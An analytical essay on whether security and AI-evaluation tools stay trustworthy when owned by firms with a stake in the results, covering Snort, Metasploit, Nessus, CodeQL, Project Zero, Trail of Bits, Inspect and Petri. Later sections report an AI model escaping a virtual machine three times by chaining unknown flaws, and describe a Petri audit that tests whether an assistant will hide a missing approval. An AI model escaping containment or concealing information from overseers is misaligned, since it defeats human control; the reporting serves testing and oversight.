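OpenAI has owned Promptfoo for less than a year, too short a time to judge how well it will maintain the open-source project. Some older security tools have had new owners for much longer. Like red-teaming software, these tools become less useful unless someone keeps writing new tests for them. Rapid7 bought Metasploit, which attacks a computer system to test its defences, in 2009. Cisco bought the company behind Snort, which watches networks for attacks, in 2013. GitHub acquired CodeQL, which searches programs for security flaws, when it bought Semmle in 2019. Tenable closed the code of Nessus, which scans computers for known weaknesses, in 2005, even though there had been no sale.

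### Snort before and after Cisco

Martin Roesch started Snort in 1998 and later founded Sourcefire to sell products built on it. Snort's engine reads network traffic and compares it with a set of rules, each describing the signs of a particular attack.

Sourcefire published the engine under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use and change GPL code, but anyone who distributes a changed version must share its source code on the same terms. In March 2005, however, Sourcefire began to publish new rules under a licence that restricted commercial redistribution, and it offered them to paying subscribers five days early. *Rules licensing changes* (Evans, 2005), a reply, quotes the announcement, in which Roesch complained that other companies were redistributing the rules without helping to pay for them. By March 2013 free users had to wait 30 days. Cisco completed its purchase that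 October and inherited a system in which paying subscribers got new rules first.

Cisco paid $2.7 billion for Sourcefire, and Roesch promised that Snort would always be free, according to Network Computing's *Cisco Buys IPS Specialist Sourcefire for $2.7 Billion*. Cisco planned to use Snort's engine and rules in its own firewalls, which gave it a commercial reason to keep improving them.

Snort's engine has stayed open source. Cisco officially released Snort 3, a complete overhaul, in January 2021, when the tool had more than 600,000 registered users, according to SecurityWeek's *Snort 3 Becomes Generally Available*. In 2024, Cisco also published the code of SnortML, which uses machine learning to detect attacks that no existing rule describes.

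Cisco became less generous with Snort's rules. The Snort blog (2014) described three tiers. Community rules, submitted by users, were free under the GPL. Registered users could get Cisco's larger set for free after 30 days but could not redistribute it. Businesses that wanted those rules immediately paid $399.99 a year for each sensor.

In August 2015 Cisco announced on the Snort (2015) blog that free users would never get its rules for a new group of flaws, almost all of them "zero-day" flaws, which have no fix yet. Only subscribers and customers of Cisco's own security products would get these rules, in a protected format that they could not read. Cisco expected the vast majority of its rules to still reach free users after 30 days.

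Permanently withholding a few rules can eventually leave free users missing more rules than delaying every rule would. If Cisco writes ten rules a week, a 30-day delay means free users are always missing about 43 of the newest. If Cisco also permanently withholds one rule in twenty, free users will be missing roughly another 26 after one year and 130 after five. The harm grows more slowly than the number of missing rules because companies fix old flaws.

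On 21 October 2026, Cisco announced on the Snort (2026) blog that it had ended support for every open-source version of Snort 2, including new rules. Nine months earlier, in January, it had advised people who wanted to stay on Snort 2 to move to version 2.9.20, which it planned to support the longest. Cisco also said it had paused releases of Snort 3 while it looked for and fixed flaws in the code, some of which were reported with the help of AI.

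### Suricata

Snort users who dislike Cisco's decisions can switch to Suricata, a free engine that does much the same job. Its lead developer, Victor Julien, had worked on an offshoot of Snort and objected to Sourcefire's handling of outside contributors.

In June 2007 Sourcefire changed the licence notices in Snort's source files to stop anyone from moving the code to a new version of the GPL. In its hurry, it also changed the notices on files that outsiders had written. In *What's up with Snort's license?*, Roesch (2007) admitted mistakes and said that Sourcefire had corrected them.

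A second dispute was about the planned Snort 3.0. Contributors would keep the copyright to their code but give Sourcefire a permanent right to release it under other licences, including paid ones. Shimel (2007), an executive at the security company StillSecure, called this "Not very inviting" in *What's up with Snort's license?*. Roesch defended the terms by saying that Sourcefire now wrote most of Snort, because outside contributions had fallen substantially since the company's founding.

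The Open Information Security Foundation (OISF), a US nonprofit, released Suricata in July 2010. The US Department of Homeland Security, the Navy and several security companies paid for it, according to Dark Reading's *DHS Releases Intrusion Detection Software* (2010). The foundation's organisers expected the grants to run out within a few years. According to a reply reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Notes from OISF Meeting in DC* (2009), companies would then provide much of the money in return for a licence to build Suricata into their products. The community would elect the board, so no company could take over as long as enough people voted.

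The plan worked. Open Source Security (2025) reports that the foundation had 11 employees, ten of them developers, and had lost only one developer in 12 years. Suricata is licensed under the GPL, so a company that sells a product containing it would normally have to share the source code. Foundation members can get a copy without that condition, which gives companies a reason to join. Suricata 8 came out in July 2025, and OISF's *Suricata Newsletter for September 2025* (2025) announced plans for version 9 in mid-2027.

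Promptfoo's users could not easily copy this arrangement. Kelley Misata, the foundation's president, told Open Source Security that fundraising is very hard for a project with a highly permissive licence. Promptfoo's permissive MIT licence already lets companies use the code in closed products for free, so a foundation that maintained a fork would have to sell something else.

Suricata's developers also faced a surge of AI-assisted reports of flaws in 2026. OISF said its 19 May versions were the first to reflect this surge, and urged users to upgrade. Cisco published repairs from its long review of Snort 3 in October. The two projects may have had different flaws to repair, so Cisco was not necessarily slower. But users of the free Snort engine had to either wait for Cisco to resume releases or repair the code themselves.

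### Metasploit

Metasploit is the best example of what a buyer can add. Its founder, HD Moore, and his collaborators worked on it in their spare time before the sale. Rapid7, which sold a vulnerability scanner called NeXpose, bought the project in October 2009 and hired Moore as its chief security officer and Metasploit's chief architect. Moore told Dark Reading that he could now finish a feature in a business day instead of a weekend (*Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7*).

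Higgins (2009) reported in *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7* that Rapid7 planned to assign five researchers to Metasploit at first. It also set out to hire an exploit developer, an interface designer and a quality tester. Moore wrote in Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009) that there were no plans to change the licence or the way the community developed the tool. Metasploit used the BSD licence, which, like the MIT licence, lets anyone build closed products from the code. Rapid7 kept the framework open and later sold commercial editions, such as Metasploit Pro.

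Hiring a project's volunteers can make it hard to tell whether outsiders have lost interest. Some of the five researchers had already contributed to Metasploit regularly. If three volunteers supply 30 of a project's 100 monthly changes and the buyer hires all three, the outside share falls by 30 percentage points even though nobody has left. A fair comparison would exclude the people the buyer hired and count the other contributors before and after the sale.

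Rapid7 also gained from keeping Metasploit good, because it used the technology in NeXpose, its paid scanner. According to the letter in Help Net Security's *Open source penetration testing framework Metasploit acquired by Rapid7*, Rapid7 planned to use Metasploit to improve NeXpose while putting more staff on the free framework. OpenAI has a similar incentive while it builds Promptfoo's technology into Frontier.

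### Nessus closed without a buyer

Moore and Rapid7 both knew that users would think of Nessus, which became closed source without a sale. Renaud Deraison, who wrote Nessus, started Tenable around it in 2002. On 5 October 2005 he announced that version 3 would be free of charge but that Tenable would not publish its source code. That same week, Check Point announced that it would buy Sourcefire and promised to keep Snort open, according to kliston in *Open-source Newsbits*. The purchase later fell through, and Snort stayed open.

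Deraison told the mailing list that rivals were selling or renting devices with Nessus inside, and that Tenable was therefore paying to improve its competitors' products. *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005) also quotes his complaint that "virtually nobody" had helped to improve the scanning engine in six years. By his count, 75,000 organisations used Nessus, but few people helped develop it.

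Tenable had already tightened its terms that February, while the engine was still open. It put more restrictions on the plugins (Nessus's individual tests) and required consultants to fax a request for permission before using Nessus on a client's systems, according to Fyodor (2005), in *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*. The permission rule may have mattered more to independent testers than losing the source code.

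Many users lost little, because Nessus 3 was on average twice as fast as Nessus 2 on local networks and Tenable continued to maintain the open version. Tenable's *A new direction for open source* reported that the company had since gained far more users, most of them on Windows and not especially interested in open source. People who wanted to inspect or adapt the new engine lost the most.

Greenbone, the German company that now leads OpenVAS, says that several forks of the old code appeared in 2006 and that only OpenVAS is still active. For two years its developers did little more than tidy the code. In 2008 Greenbone's founders set up the company to sell products based on OpenVAS, and two other companies, Secpod and Security Space, began to write tests. They first had to delete several thousand tests whose licences were unclear or incompatible. OpenVAS 2.0 came out that December, according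 to Internet News' *OpenVAS Charts Its Own Forked Course* (2008), more than three years after Deraison's announcement.

Greenbone then had the same problem as Tenable. Other companies sold OpenVAS as their own work or as a cheaper alternative to Greenbone's products, and few contributed anything. Until 2017, Greenbone released its tests to everyone after 14 days. It then removed the delay but reserved tests for enterprise products for its customers. The software itself is still open source. According to Greenbone's *Feed comparison*, the free tests now cover Microsoft Office and Ubuntu Linux, but not Microsoft Exchange or Cisco's equipment. An insurer that scans an Exchange mail server with the free version may therefore get a clean report even though OpenVAS never tested for Exchange's flaws.

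### CodeQL, whose owner makes software it can examine

CodeQL is the closest parallel to a testing tool owned by a model developer. Its owner, GitHub, belongs to Microsoft, which publishes a lot of software that CodeQL can check for flaws.

CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. Each query describes one kind of mistake, such as putting text a visitor typed straight into a database command. GitHub's engineers and outside contributors write the queries, according to GitHub's *About the CodeQL CLI*, and anyone may read and reuse them under an open-source licence. The engine that runs the queries was closed-source under Semmle and remained so after the sale.

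GitHub's (2020) terms for the engine allowed free use for academic research, demonstrations and the analysis of open-source code. Automated analysis of open-source code was free only if the code was hosted on GitHub's website. Using the engine on private code required a paid licence. An insurer, for example, could read every query for free but would have to pay to run them on its own claims software.

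The terms could also hinder independent testers who were willing to pay. In *CodeQL Information*, a post on GitHub's forum, a security reviewer described having a client's permission to examine its code but not to upload it anywhere. According to the post, GitHub's sales staff would offer only a licence that required hosting the code through GitHub's enterprise product. This is one customer's account, and GitHub may simply have had no suitable product to sell. But the reviewer still could not use CodeQL for the job, even though its queries were open.

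Open queries make some kinds of favouritism hard to hide. If GitHub deleted a query that found a common mistake in Microsoft's programs, outsiders could see the change and restore the query. A fault in the engine would be less obvious. If the engine failed to follow data through a widely used Microsoft library, for example, a good query could return no results. The terms forbade users to reverse-engineer the engine, so outsiders would have to test it. A researcher could put 100 known flaws into open-source programs, half of them involving that library, and see whether CodeQL missed more of those. These hypothetical examples are not evidence that GitHub has favoured Microsoft's software.

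### What predicted good treatment of users

The table shows the current position of the six tools, except that the entry on Nessus's tests describes the terms in 2005.

| Tool | Ownership | Code | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | Rapid7 bought it in 2009 | Open (BSD) | Free in the framework, with more features in paid editions |
| Snort | Cisco bought Sourcefire in 2013 | Open (GPL) | Most free after 30 days, some for customers only |
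| CodeQL | GitHub bought Semmle in 2019 | Engine closed before and after | Open |
| Nessus | Never sold separately from Tenable | Closed from version 3 | Free after a delay |
| OpenVAS | Led by Greenbone since 2008 | Open (GPL family) | Some for customers only since 2017 |
| Suricata | Nonprofit foundation | Open (GPL) | Mostly from other suppliers |

None of the three buyers closed code that had been open. Three sales are too few to establish a rule, and tools that a buyer quietly abandoned are less likely to be well known. Still, free users of these tools lost out more from companies reserving newer or better tests for paying customers than from licence changes. Sourcefire, Tenable and Greenbone all did this, and none of them had been bought when they started. Writing tests is a continuing expense, and a company that gives them all away also gives them to its competitors. OpenAI's promise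 to keep Promptfoo's licence is therefore less valuable than a promise to release new attacks for free would be.

How easily a company can close the code depends on who owns the contributions. Tenable could close its code because outsiders had written almost none of the engine. If 200 people each hold the copyright to part of a GPL program and haven't granted the right to relicense it, the company has to get their permission or replace their work. Sourcefire's terms for Snort 3.0 would have removed that obstacle. The BSD and MIT licenses pose hardly any such obstacle, so Promptfoo's many contributors give its users little protection against a closed successor.

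Outside maintainers can keep a project going if its owner loses interest, but they are hard to recruit when one company does most of the work. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) lists 13 studies that discuss reduced openness, six that discuss a loss of volunteers and four that discuss greater visibility for the project. The counts don't measure how often these effects occur, and most companies in open source have not bought the project they work on.

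*Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) measured what happened when a project's main sponsor withdrew. Mozilla, which had long supported the programming language Rust, laid off many of its staff in 2020. The study compared later activity across Rust's open-source libraries with a projection of the earlier trend. After 20 weeks, the numbers of new projects and new developers were both more than 20% below the projection, but existing developers did not leave or abandon their projects significantly more often. Other events in 2020 could explain part of the drop, and an acquisition may have different effects from the loss of a sponsor. But if the pattern holds for acquisitions, a count of Promptfoo's current contributors would not show the early damage, and a count of newcomers from outside OpenAI would be more informative.

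A funded rival gives users a tool to switch to. Suricata was already three years old when Cisco bought Sourcefire, whereas Nessus users waited about three years for a strong fork. It is hard to say how much Suricata restrained Cisco, which had its own reasons to maintain a good engine and began withholding rules in 2015 despite the competition. Funding seems to have mattered more than the right to fork. Suricata had government grants from the start, and OpenVAS made little progress until companies saw a way to make money from it.

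### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

Security companies seldom make the products their scanners test. Greenbone does not sell Microsoft Exchange, so missing a flaw in Exchange makes its scanner worse without benefiting the company. An AI developer that owns a red-teaming tool may lose a few of the tool's customers if the tool misses a flaw in the developer's own model, but it may also sell more of the model.

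Cisco is a partial exception because it also makes network equipment. In January 2021 the Snort (2021) blog announced rules to block attacks on critical flaws in Cisco's own products for connecting companies' offices. This is only mildly reassuring, because Cisco had disclosed those flaws the same week, so withholding the rules would have exposed its customers without keeping the flaws secret. An owner has more to gain from a lenient test when nobody else knows about the flaw, as is often the case when a developer's model is not yet public.

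Outsiders can also check a security scanner against public lists of known flaws. If a list contains 40 new flaws in one company's products and the scanner has tests for 25 of them, they can easily identify the other 15. The lists have gaps too, and Greenbone warns that some public databases now fully process only a fraction of new entries. No comparable list covers all the attacks that work on a particular AI model, so a customer cannot easily count the attacks a red-teaming tool misses.

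Scanner results are also usually easier to verify than AI graders' scores. Where possible, Greenbone's tests send a harmless signal to a computer and check whether it reacts as a vulnerable one would. If two scanners give different results, an engineer can examine the computer to find out which is right. If two AI graders score a chatbot's partial refusal differently, there may be no fact that shows which score is right.

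## Security testers who judged their owners and clients

Security companies also sell judgements, such as an audit of a bank's software or a ranking of antivirus products. People who rely on these judgements have to trust that the tester looked in the right places and published what it found, whereas anyone can read an open-source tool's tests. Security testers were judging their clients, and sometimes their own employers, long before AI developers began buying evaluation companies.

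### @stake and Dan Geer

Dan Geer was a founder and the chief technical officer of @stake, a security consultancy in Boston. On 24 September 2003 he and six other experts published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) through the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. They argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk, because if most computers run the same operating system, one flaw can expose them all.

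Within two days, the press reported that @stake had fired Geer. Weisman (2003) wrote in *@stake Uproots Geer's Career After Anti-Microsoft Report* that the firm had close ties to Microsoft, and *The Cost of Principle* (2003) called Microsoft one of @stake's biggest customers.

An unnamed @stake official told Computerworld that Geer, as a company officer, should have known that Microsoft was a client. The official said the report's content was not the problem and called the dismissal "a matter of ethics and respect for clients", according to an excerpt posted on the Full Disclosure mailing list. According to the digital rights group EDRi, @stake's reason was that Geer had not obtained its approval for a report that contradicted the company's views. In *Geer Says He Knew What Was @Stake*, Geer called the work "simply business as usual".

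@stake had some grounds for complaint. The CCIA was campaigning against Microsoft, and *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003) quotes a reporter who called the paper the group's "latest salvo". Because the paper carried the name of @stake's chief technical officer, readers could easily have taken it for the company's own position.

@stake said that Microsoft had put no pressure on it, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft did. *The Cost of Principle* suggests that the firm may have put the pressure on itself. In that case, a rule against client interference would not have saved Geer's job. Self-imposed pressure would also be harder to guard against than a threat, because a manager's guess about what a client would dislike leaves no record, whereas a client's demand might leave one.

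The report was an argument about market power, not the result of a test, so the episode isn't evidence that @stake ever audited Microsoft's software leniently. But its remaining employees had seen that even a founder could lose his job for publicly criticizing a large client.

Symantec, which sold antivirus software, bought @stake about a year later, in 2004, so @stake's consultants were no longer neutral advisers on which security products to buy. Symantec also acquired L0phtCrack, a program that tests whether passwords are easy to guess. It eventually stopped selling the program, and users waited years for the next version. L0phtCrack's original developers bought it back in 2009. Two of them had founded another testing company, Veracode, in the meantime.

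### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

NSS Labs, in Austin, Texas, tested competing security products against the same attacks and published the results. It sold reports to companies choosing a product. It also sold the products' makers private tests and the right to advertise good results.

CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects laptops and servers, had paid NSS for private tests of its Falcon product. It thought NSS had done them badly and declined to take part in a public comparison. NSS got access to Falcon through a reseller and tested it anyway. CrowdStrike found out and cut off access before the test was complete. In February 2017, days before NSS was due to present the results at a large security conference, CrowdStrike sued in a federal court in Delaware. It argued that NSS had broken its contract and the software's terms of use, and asked the court to stop publication.

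The judge refused, and NSS published the results the next day. It gave Falcon its lowest rating, "Caution", based on a partial test. The lawsuit continued, and in 2018 NSS filed its own, accusing CrowdStrike, two other security companies and an industry standards group of conspiring to prevent independent tests.

NSS and CrowdStrike settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS withdrew the rating and said that its test had been incomplete, that its testers had not properly switched on Falcon's preventive features, and that the results were inaccurate. NSS closed in October 2020, citing the effects of the pandemic.

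NSS may have issued the retraction because it had set up the product wrongly. In that case, CrowdStrike was right to object, and buyers had been relying on a bad rating for two years. Or NSS, a small laboratory, may have conceded more than it believed in order to escape an expensive lawsuit. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because the settlement terms are secret. A second laboratory could have resolved most of the dispute in 2017 by repeating the test with the preventive features on, but it would have needed CrowdStrike's permission.

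CrowdStrike owned no part of NSS, and NSS was willing to offend it, but NSS still depended on CrowdStrike for access to the product. The court protected NSS's right to publish the results it had but did not make CrowdStrike let it finish the test. AI developers have similar control over access because they can close a tester's account, and their contracts with outside laboratories often restrict publication too.

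### Project Zero's rules

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to find serious flaws in widely used software, made by Google or other companies. The team works for Google, so its tests of Google's products are first-party assessments in the ISO/IEC sense. Other companies, including Google's rivals, still take its findings very seriously.

Google's Project Zero team sends the software's maker a technical description of each flaw, and the maker has 90 days to fix it. The team's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a maker that releases a fix on day 47. Project Zero waits another 30 days, so that users can install the fix, and publishes the details on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes them then, though a maker that can finish within another 14 days may ask for an extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

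Project Zero added the 14-day extension in 2015, after causing a dispute by publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

The team made another change in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the maker's name, the product and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The main purpose was to alert companies that build on other companies' components. A phone maker, for example, may not know that the maker of its chips has a fix ready. The early notice also makes it harder to suppress a finding. If Google wanted its own team to keep quiet about a flaw in Android, it would have to stop the report within days or explain why the flaw had disappeared from the public list.

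The same trial covers Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind that uses AI to look for security flaws. At least one frontier developer therefore already follows a public timetable for flaws that its AI finds, including those in its own products.

### How quickly Google and its rivals fix flaws

Schoen (2022) published the time that each maker took to fix the flaws that Project Zero had reported between 2019 and 2021.

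| Maker | Flaws fixed | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 90% | 46 |
| Adobe | 19 | 79% | 65 |
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Samsung | 10 | 80% | 72 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 109 |

Google's large lead over Apple and Microsoft in average fix time depends heavily on its web browser, Chrome. Chrome got fixes to users in 30 days on average, compared with 38 for Firefox and 73 for WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari. Schoen thinks this is partly because Google releases new versions of Chrome so often. If all 40 of the Chrome flaws are among Google's 56, the other 16 took about 79 days on average, which is close to Microsoft's figure. Google had no lead on phones. Flaws took 70 days to fix on iPhones and 72 on both Samsung's phones and Google's Pixels, although there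 were only six Pixel flaws. Schoen also warns that the samples are small and that researchers' choices of target can shift the averages.

Google's recent record is worse. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 107 reports from 2026 when the team updated it on 3 November. Fourteen were about Google's products. Google had fixed six, in an average of 50 days, and three were still within the deadline. The other five, four in Pixel phones and one in Android, were past the deadline and still unfixed. The only other overdue flaw on the list was Samsung's.

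The 50-day average leaves out the slowest cases because they have no fix date yet. The two oldest overdue flaws had gone unfixed for 231 days. Even if Google had fixed all five overdue flaws on 3 November, the average for all 11 would have been 119 days.

The previous year's list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, has similar examples. Google took about 200 days for three flaws in BigWave, a video component of Pixel phones. Meta took 148 days for its one listed flaw, and Microsoft took between 75 and 103 days for flaws in Windows.

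### What makes Project Zero credible

Google's own security testers keep a public list of overdue flaws, and five of the six are Google's. A team that wanted to protect Google would be unlikely to publish such a list. It is better evidence of independence than a promise because it makes the owner look bad. But it also weakens the argument that a company will fix its products faster if it owns the people who test them, since Google employs some of the best flaw-finders in the world and still repeatedly missed its own team's deadline.

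The fixed deadline probably does most to protect the team. A Google manager who wants a delay has to ask for a visible exception to a rule that also applies to Apple and Microsoft. Google Project Zero (2019, since updated) lists ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. They include Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors, which the team kept private for 216 days. Four others were for flaws in Samsung modems that some Pixel phones also contained. Google therefore benefited from some of the exceptions, but so did many other companies and their customers.

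Other people can also check Project Zero's findings, because it publishes enough detail for an engineer to reproduce a flaw, often with working code. If it exaggerated a flaw in Apple's software, Apple could demonstrate the mistake. NSS Labs' rating of Falcon was much harder to check because it depended on how the lab had set up the product, and few people could repeat the test.

Other Google employees don't normally see Project Zero's reports before publication, and the team reports flaws in Google's products through the same channel as an outside researcher. Outsiders have to rely on Google's account of these practices. They can more easily see that Project Zero doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines, so it doesn't have to worry about losing a client, as @stake did with Microsoft.

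The rules apply only after the team has found a flaw, and don't govern where it looks. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that Google gains when Project Zero reduces confidence in competitors' products. Equal deadlines don't remove that advantage if the team searches rivals' software harder. The 2026 list has 44 reports about Apple's products, three times as many as about Google's. This could be a sign of bias, but 40 of the 44 concern image-handling code, so a few specialists in it could account for most of the difference.

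Schoen says that individual researchers have almost complete control over what the team studies. That protects them from a manager who wants to embarrass rivals, but it doesn't guarantee balance. Google could publish how many working days the team spends on each company's products. In the meantime, outsiders can look for flaws in Google's products. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

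Google could also abandon the arrangement, since it pays the team and no outside body enforces the deadlines. The arrangement has lasted for more than a decade partly because people would easily notice if Google dropped it or exempted itself.

An evaluation team inside an AI developer could adopt most of these rules, though some would work less well than others. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because they usually have to do much more work and find other flaws before they can use it. But anyone can copy a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. For findings like that, the team could publish the date, the affected model and the general kind of failure, but keep the prompt private until the developer had fixed the problem. It would also need to define "fixed", since a model may refuse one version of a request and accept another.

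### Trail of Bits and Patch the Planet

Trail of Bits, unlike Project Zero, works for many clients. If its early talks with OpenAI lead to a sale, its owner will compete with some of those clients. The Information reported the talks in October 2026 but could not learn the size of the possible deal. In mid-November there was still no sign of a completed sale. Trail of Bits was publishing under its own name and had not announced a sale on its blog.

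Trail of Bits was founded in 2012 and has more than 100 staff, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟收购Trail of Bits，加码网络安全业务* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It has not taken typical venture capital. The article lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI among its clients.

In an audit, Trail of Bits engineers examine a client's code and design and report the flaws they find. For a recent audit of Miden, which produces mathematical proofs that a program ran correctly, they used AI agents to help build custom tests and formal models. The firm also runs one of three auditors for a feature of the messaging app Signal. The feature checks that a user's messages are secure without making the two people in a chat compare long numbers.

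Trail of Bits maintains more than 100 open-source security projects, according to the Chinese article. One of them, zizmor, checks for unsafe settings in the automated processes that build and publish software on GitHub. The firm's entry, Buttercup, found 28 flaws in a government-sponsored contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically, winning second place and $3 million. As with the older security tools, a sale would normally leave existing open-source releases available to everyone, so the tools' users have less to fear than people who rely on the firm's audits.

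Trail of Bits also publishes unwelcome findings about other companies' products. It recently showed how to bypass Cisco's scanner for malicious add-ons to AI agents. It also reported that only two of 25 popular package managers, the tools that download and install code, checked the integrity of every package.

Trail of Bits' main project with OpenAI is Patch the Planet, which began in June 2026 and helps open-source projects find and repair security flaws. An engineer first asks a project's maintainers where they need help, then searches the code with OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. The models produce many false alarms, so, according to OpenAI, Trail of Bits' engineers check every security finding by hand before sending it to the maintainers. They also write repairs, which the maintainers can accept or refuse.

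In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects, including Python and cURL, a tool for transferring data. It submitted 64 code changes, 37 of which the maintainers had accepted, and filed 51 public reports of problems, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). It also reported some problems privately, and the maintainers of aiohttp, which handles web connections for Python programs, wrote and adopted fixes for eight of these within hours.

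By early November the project covered 72 codebases. The table, from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, shows what had happened to the problems the project had reported by then.

| Stage | Number | Share of reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| No repair written yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Repair written, waiting for maintainers | 207 | 10% |
| Repair accepted | 472 | 23% |

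The 472 accepted repairs are the most reliable measure of the project's value, because maintainers who knew the code decided each was worth having. The count does not show how serious the problems were, and an accepted repair protects no one until it reaches users. Willis wanted to shorten that delay.

Trail of Bits also published praise from maintainers. One wrote that the project had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, despite a security audit the year before and countless AI audits by other people. The praise is weaker evidence than the accepted repairs, because the firm chose which comments to publish and the maintainers had received free help. But new flaws in code that several others had already searched are hard to dismiss.

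About two-thirds of the reported problems were still unfixed after more than four months. Trail of Bits had anticipated this in June, when it wrote that finding bugs had become the easy part. More engineering time would help these projects more than a model that finds additional flaws.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits each published an account of the first week, and the accounts differ on one small point. In less than a day, GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a system that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks, but OpenAI gave the firm's estimate as "at least several weeks", which makes OpenAI's model look somewhat better. Readers can spot the difference because Trail of Bits published its own figure, which it might not do if it were part of OpenAI.

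### What a sale could improve and which audits it could compromise

Steady funding is the most obvious benefit. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the first phase of Patch the Planet, which a firm that relies on client fees would struggle to do for long. Selected projects get a week of an engineer's time. OpenAI could afford to pay for much more, which could reduce the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

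OpenAI's own systems might benefit even more. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, software meant to isolate an AI agent from the rest of the computer. The model escaped three times, the last time by finding three previously unknown flaws and combining them into a working attack. Engineers who can run this kind of test could help OpenAI build stronger barriers before it gives a new model to customers or its own staff.

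However, Trail of Bits ran this test and repaired hundreds of problems when OpenAI had no stake in the company. OpenAI also gives other outside firms access. In November 2026 it announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would use its models to test its defences alongside its own teams. A sale might guarantee that the engineers stay for years, or give them access to systems that OpenAI won't show to outsiders, but it would also take some of them away from other clients.

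The audits of OpenAI's own systems would change most, because they would become first-party assessments. A customer who wanted an outside opinion would need to find another firm. Readers would have less reason to trust a report that found no flaws, though any flaws the engineers did find would be just as real.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all compete with OpenAI in AI, and an auditor may see a client's unreleased code and unfixed weaknesses. Source code is at least as sensitive as the data orders that Google planned to move away from Scale AI, and large companies can choose other auditors, so many would probably leave, no matter what safeguards OpenAI promised.

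The audit for Signal seems fairly safe because OpenAI has no obvious interest in its result and two other auditors check the same system. Most blockchain work seems fairly safe too, since OpenAI has little at stake in it. The bigger risk for these clients is that the new owner moves the engineers to other work, as happened to the clients of Humanloop and Haize Labs.

Trail of Bits' public research on AI is more exposed. Its warning that virtual machines may not contain capable agents came from a test of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI might prefer to fix such a problem quietly before anyone published it. The @stake case suggests that OpenAI might not have to give an order, because employees might choose another subject on their own. Readers would also treat a subsidiary's praise of GPT-5.5-Cyber as advertising, even if every number was right.

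If the sale goes ahead, OpenAI could have Trail of Bits follow a version of Project Zero's rules. The firm would report flaws in OpenAI's products under the same deadlines as flaws in Google's or Microsoft's, announce each report within a week, and list every missed deadline and every exception. Patch the Planet currently lets maintainers decide how to handle disclosure, which helps volunteers with little time. The same rule for OpenAI's products would let OpenAI decide when, and perhaps whether, the public learned of a flaw.

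## Evaluation tools kept outside one developer's ownership: Inspect and Petri

Inspect and Petri, two widely used evaluation tools, have no shareholders, so a developer couldn't get control of them by buying a company, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo, whose shareholders were willing to sell. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, created Inspect, a general framework for testing models. Anthropic created Petri, which uses one AI model to test another, and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. A developer could still hire the people who maintain these tools, as Anthropic hired Humanloop's team.

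### Inspect

UK AISI published Inspect's code in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. The solver passes each question to the model, sometimes with instructions to reason step by step, criticise its own answer or use tools. The scorer then grades the model's response.

In one of Inspect's examples, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must say where she will look for it. The correct answer is "pantry", but the model may reply with a whole paragraph, so the scorer uses a model to check whether the reply means the same thing. Inspect saves the questions, responses and scores in a log, where a colleague can look up why an answer failed. To run the same test on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral, the user changes only the model's name and the account.

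A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because converting its tests to its partners' frameworks had been "quite painful" (*Apollo Is Adopting Inspect*, 2024). METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and other governments also use Inspect. In 2024, UK AISI counted more than 50 contributors, including frontier developers, and the total has since passed 240. Because so many evaluators use the same code, an error in Inspect could distort several supposedly separate assessments at once.

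It is not entirely clear who runs Inspect today. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the package page for a September release, names the institute as author and gives the licence as MIT. But Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is now a founder at Meridian Labs, and PyPI, the Python package index, lists Inspect among the 12 projects on his account. Anthropic and the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand describe Inspect as one of Meridian's tools. The government apparently still owns the project, while Meridian, a nonprofit, does much of the work.

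### How a Petri audit works

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. It needs three models: an auditor that runs the test, a target that takes it, and a judge that grades it.

The user starts with a seed, a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An insurer might write, "See whether the assistant will hide a missing approval when a busy claims manager asks it to." The auditor invents the manager, writes the target's instructions and starts a conversation. If the target tries to open a claims file, the auditor makes up its contents, so no real claim is affected. If the target refuses to hide the missing approval, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

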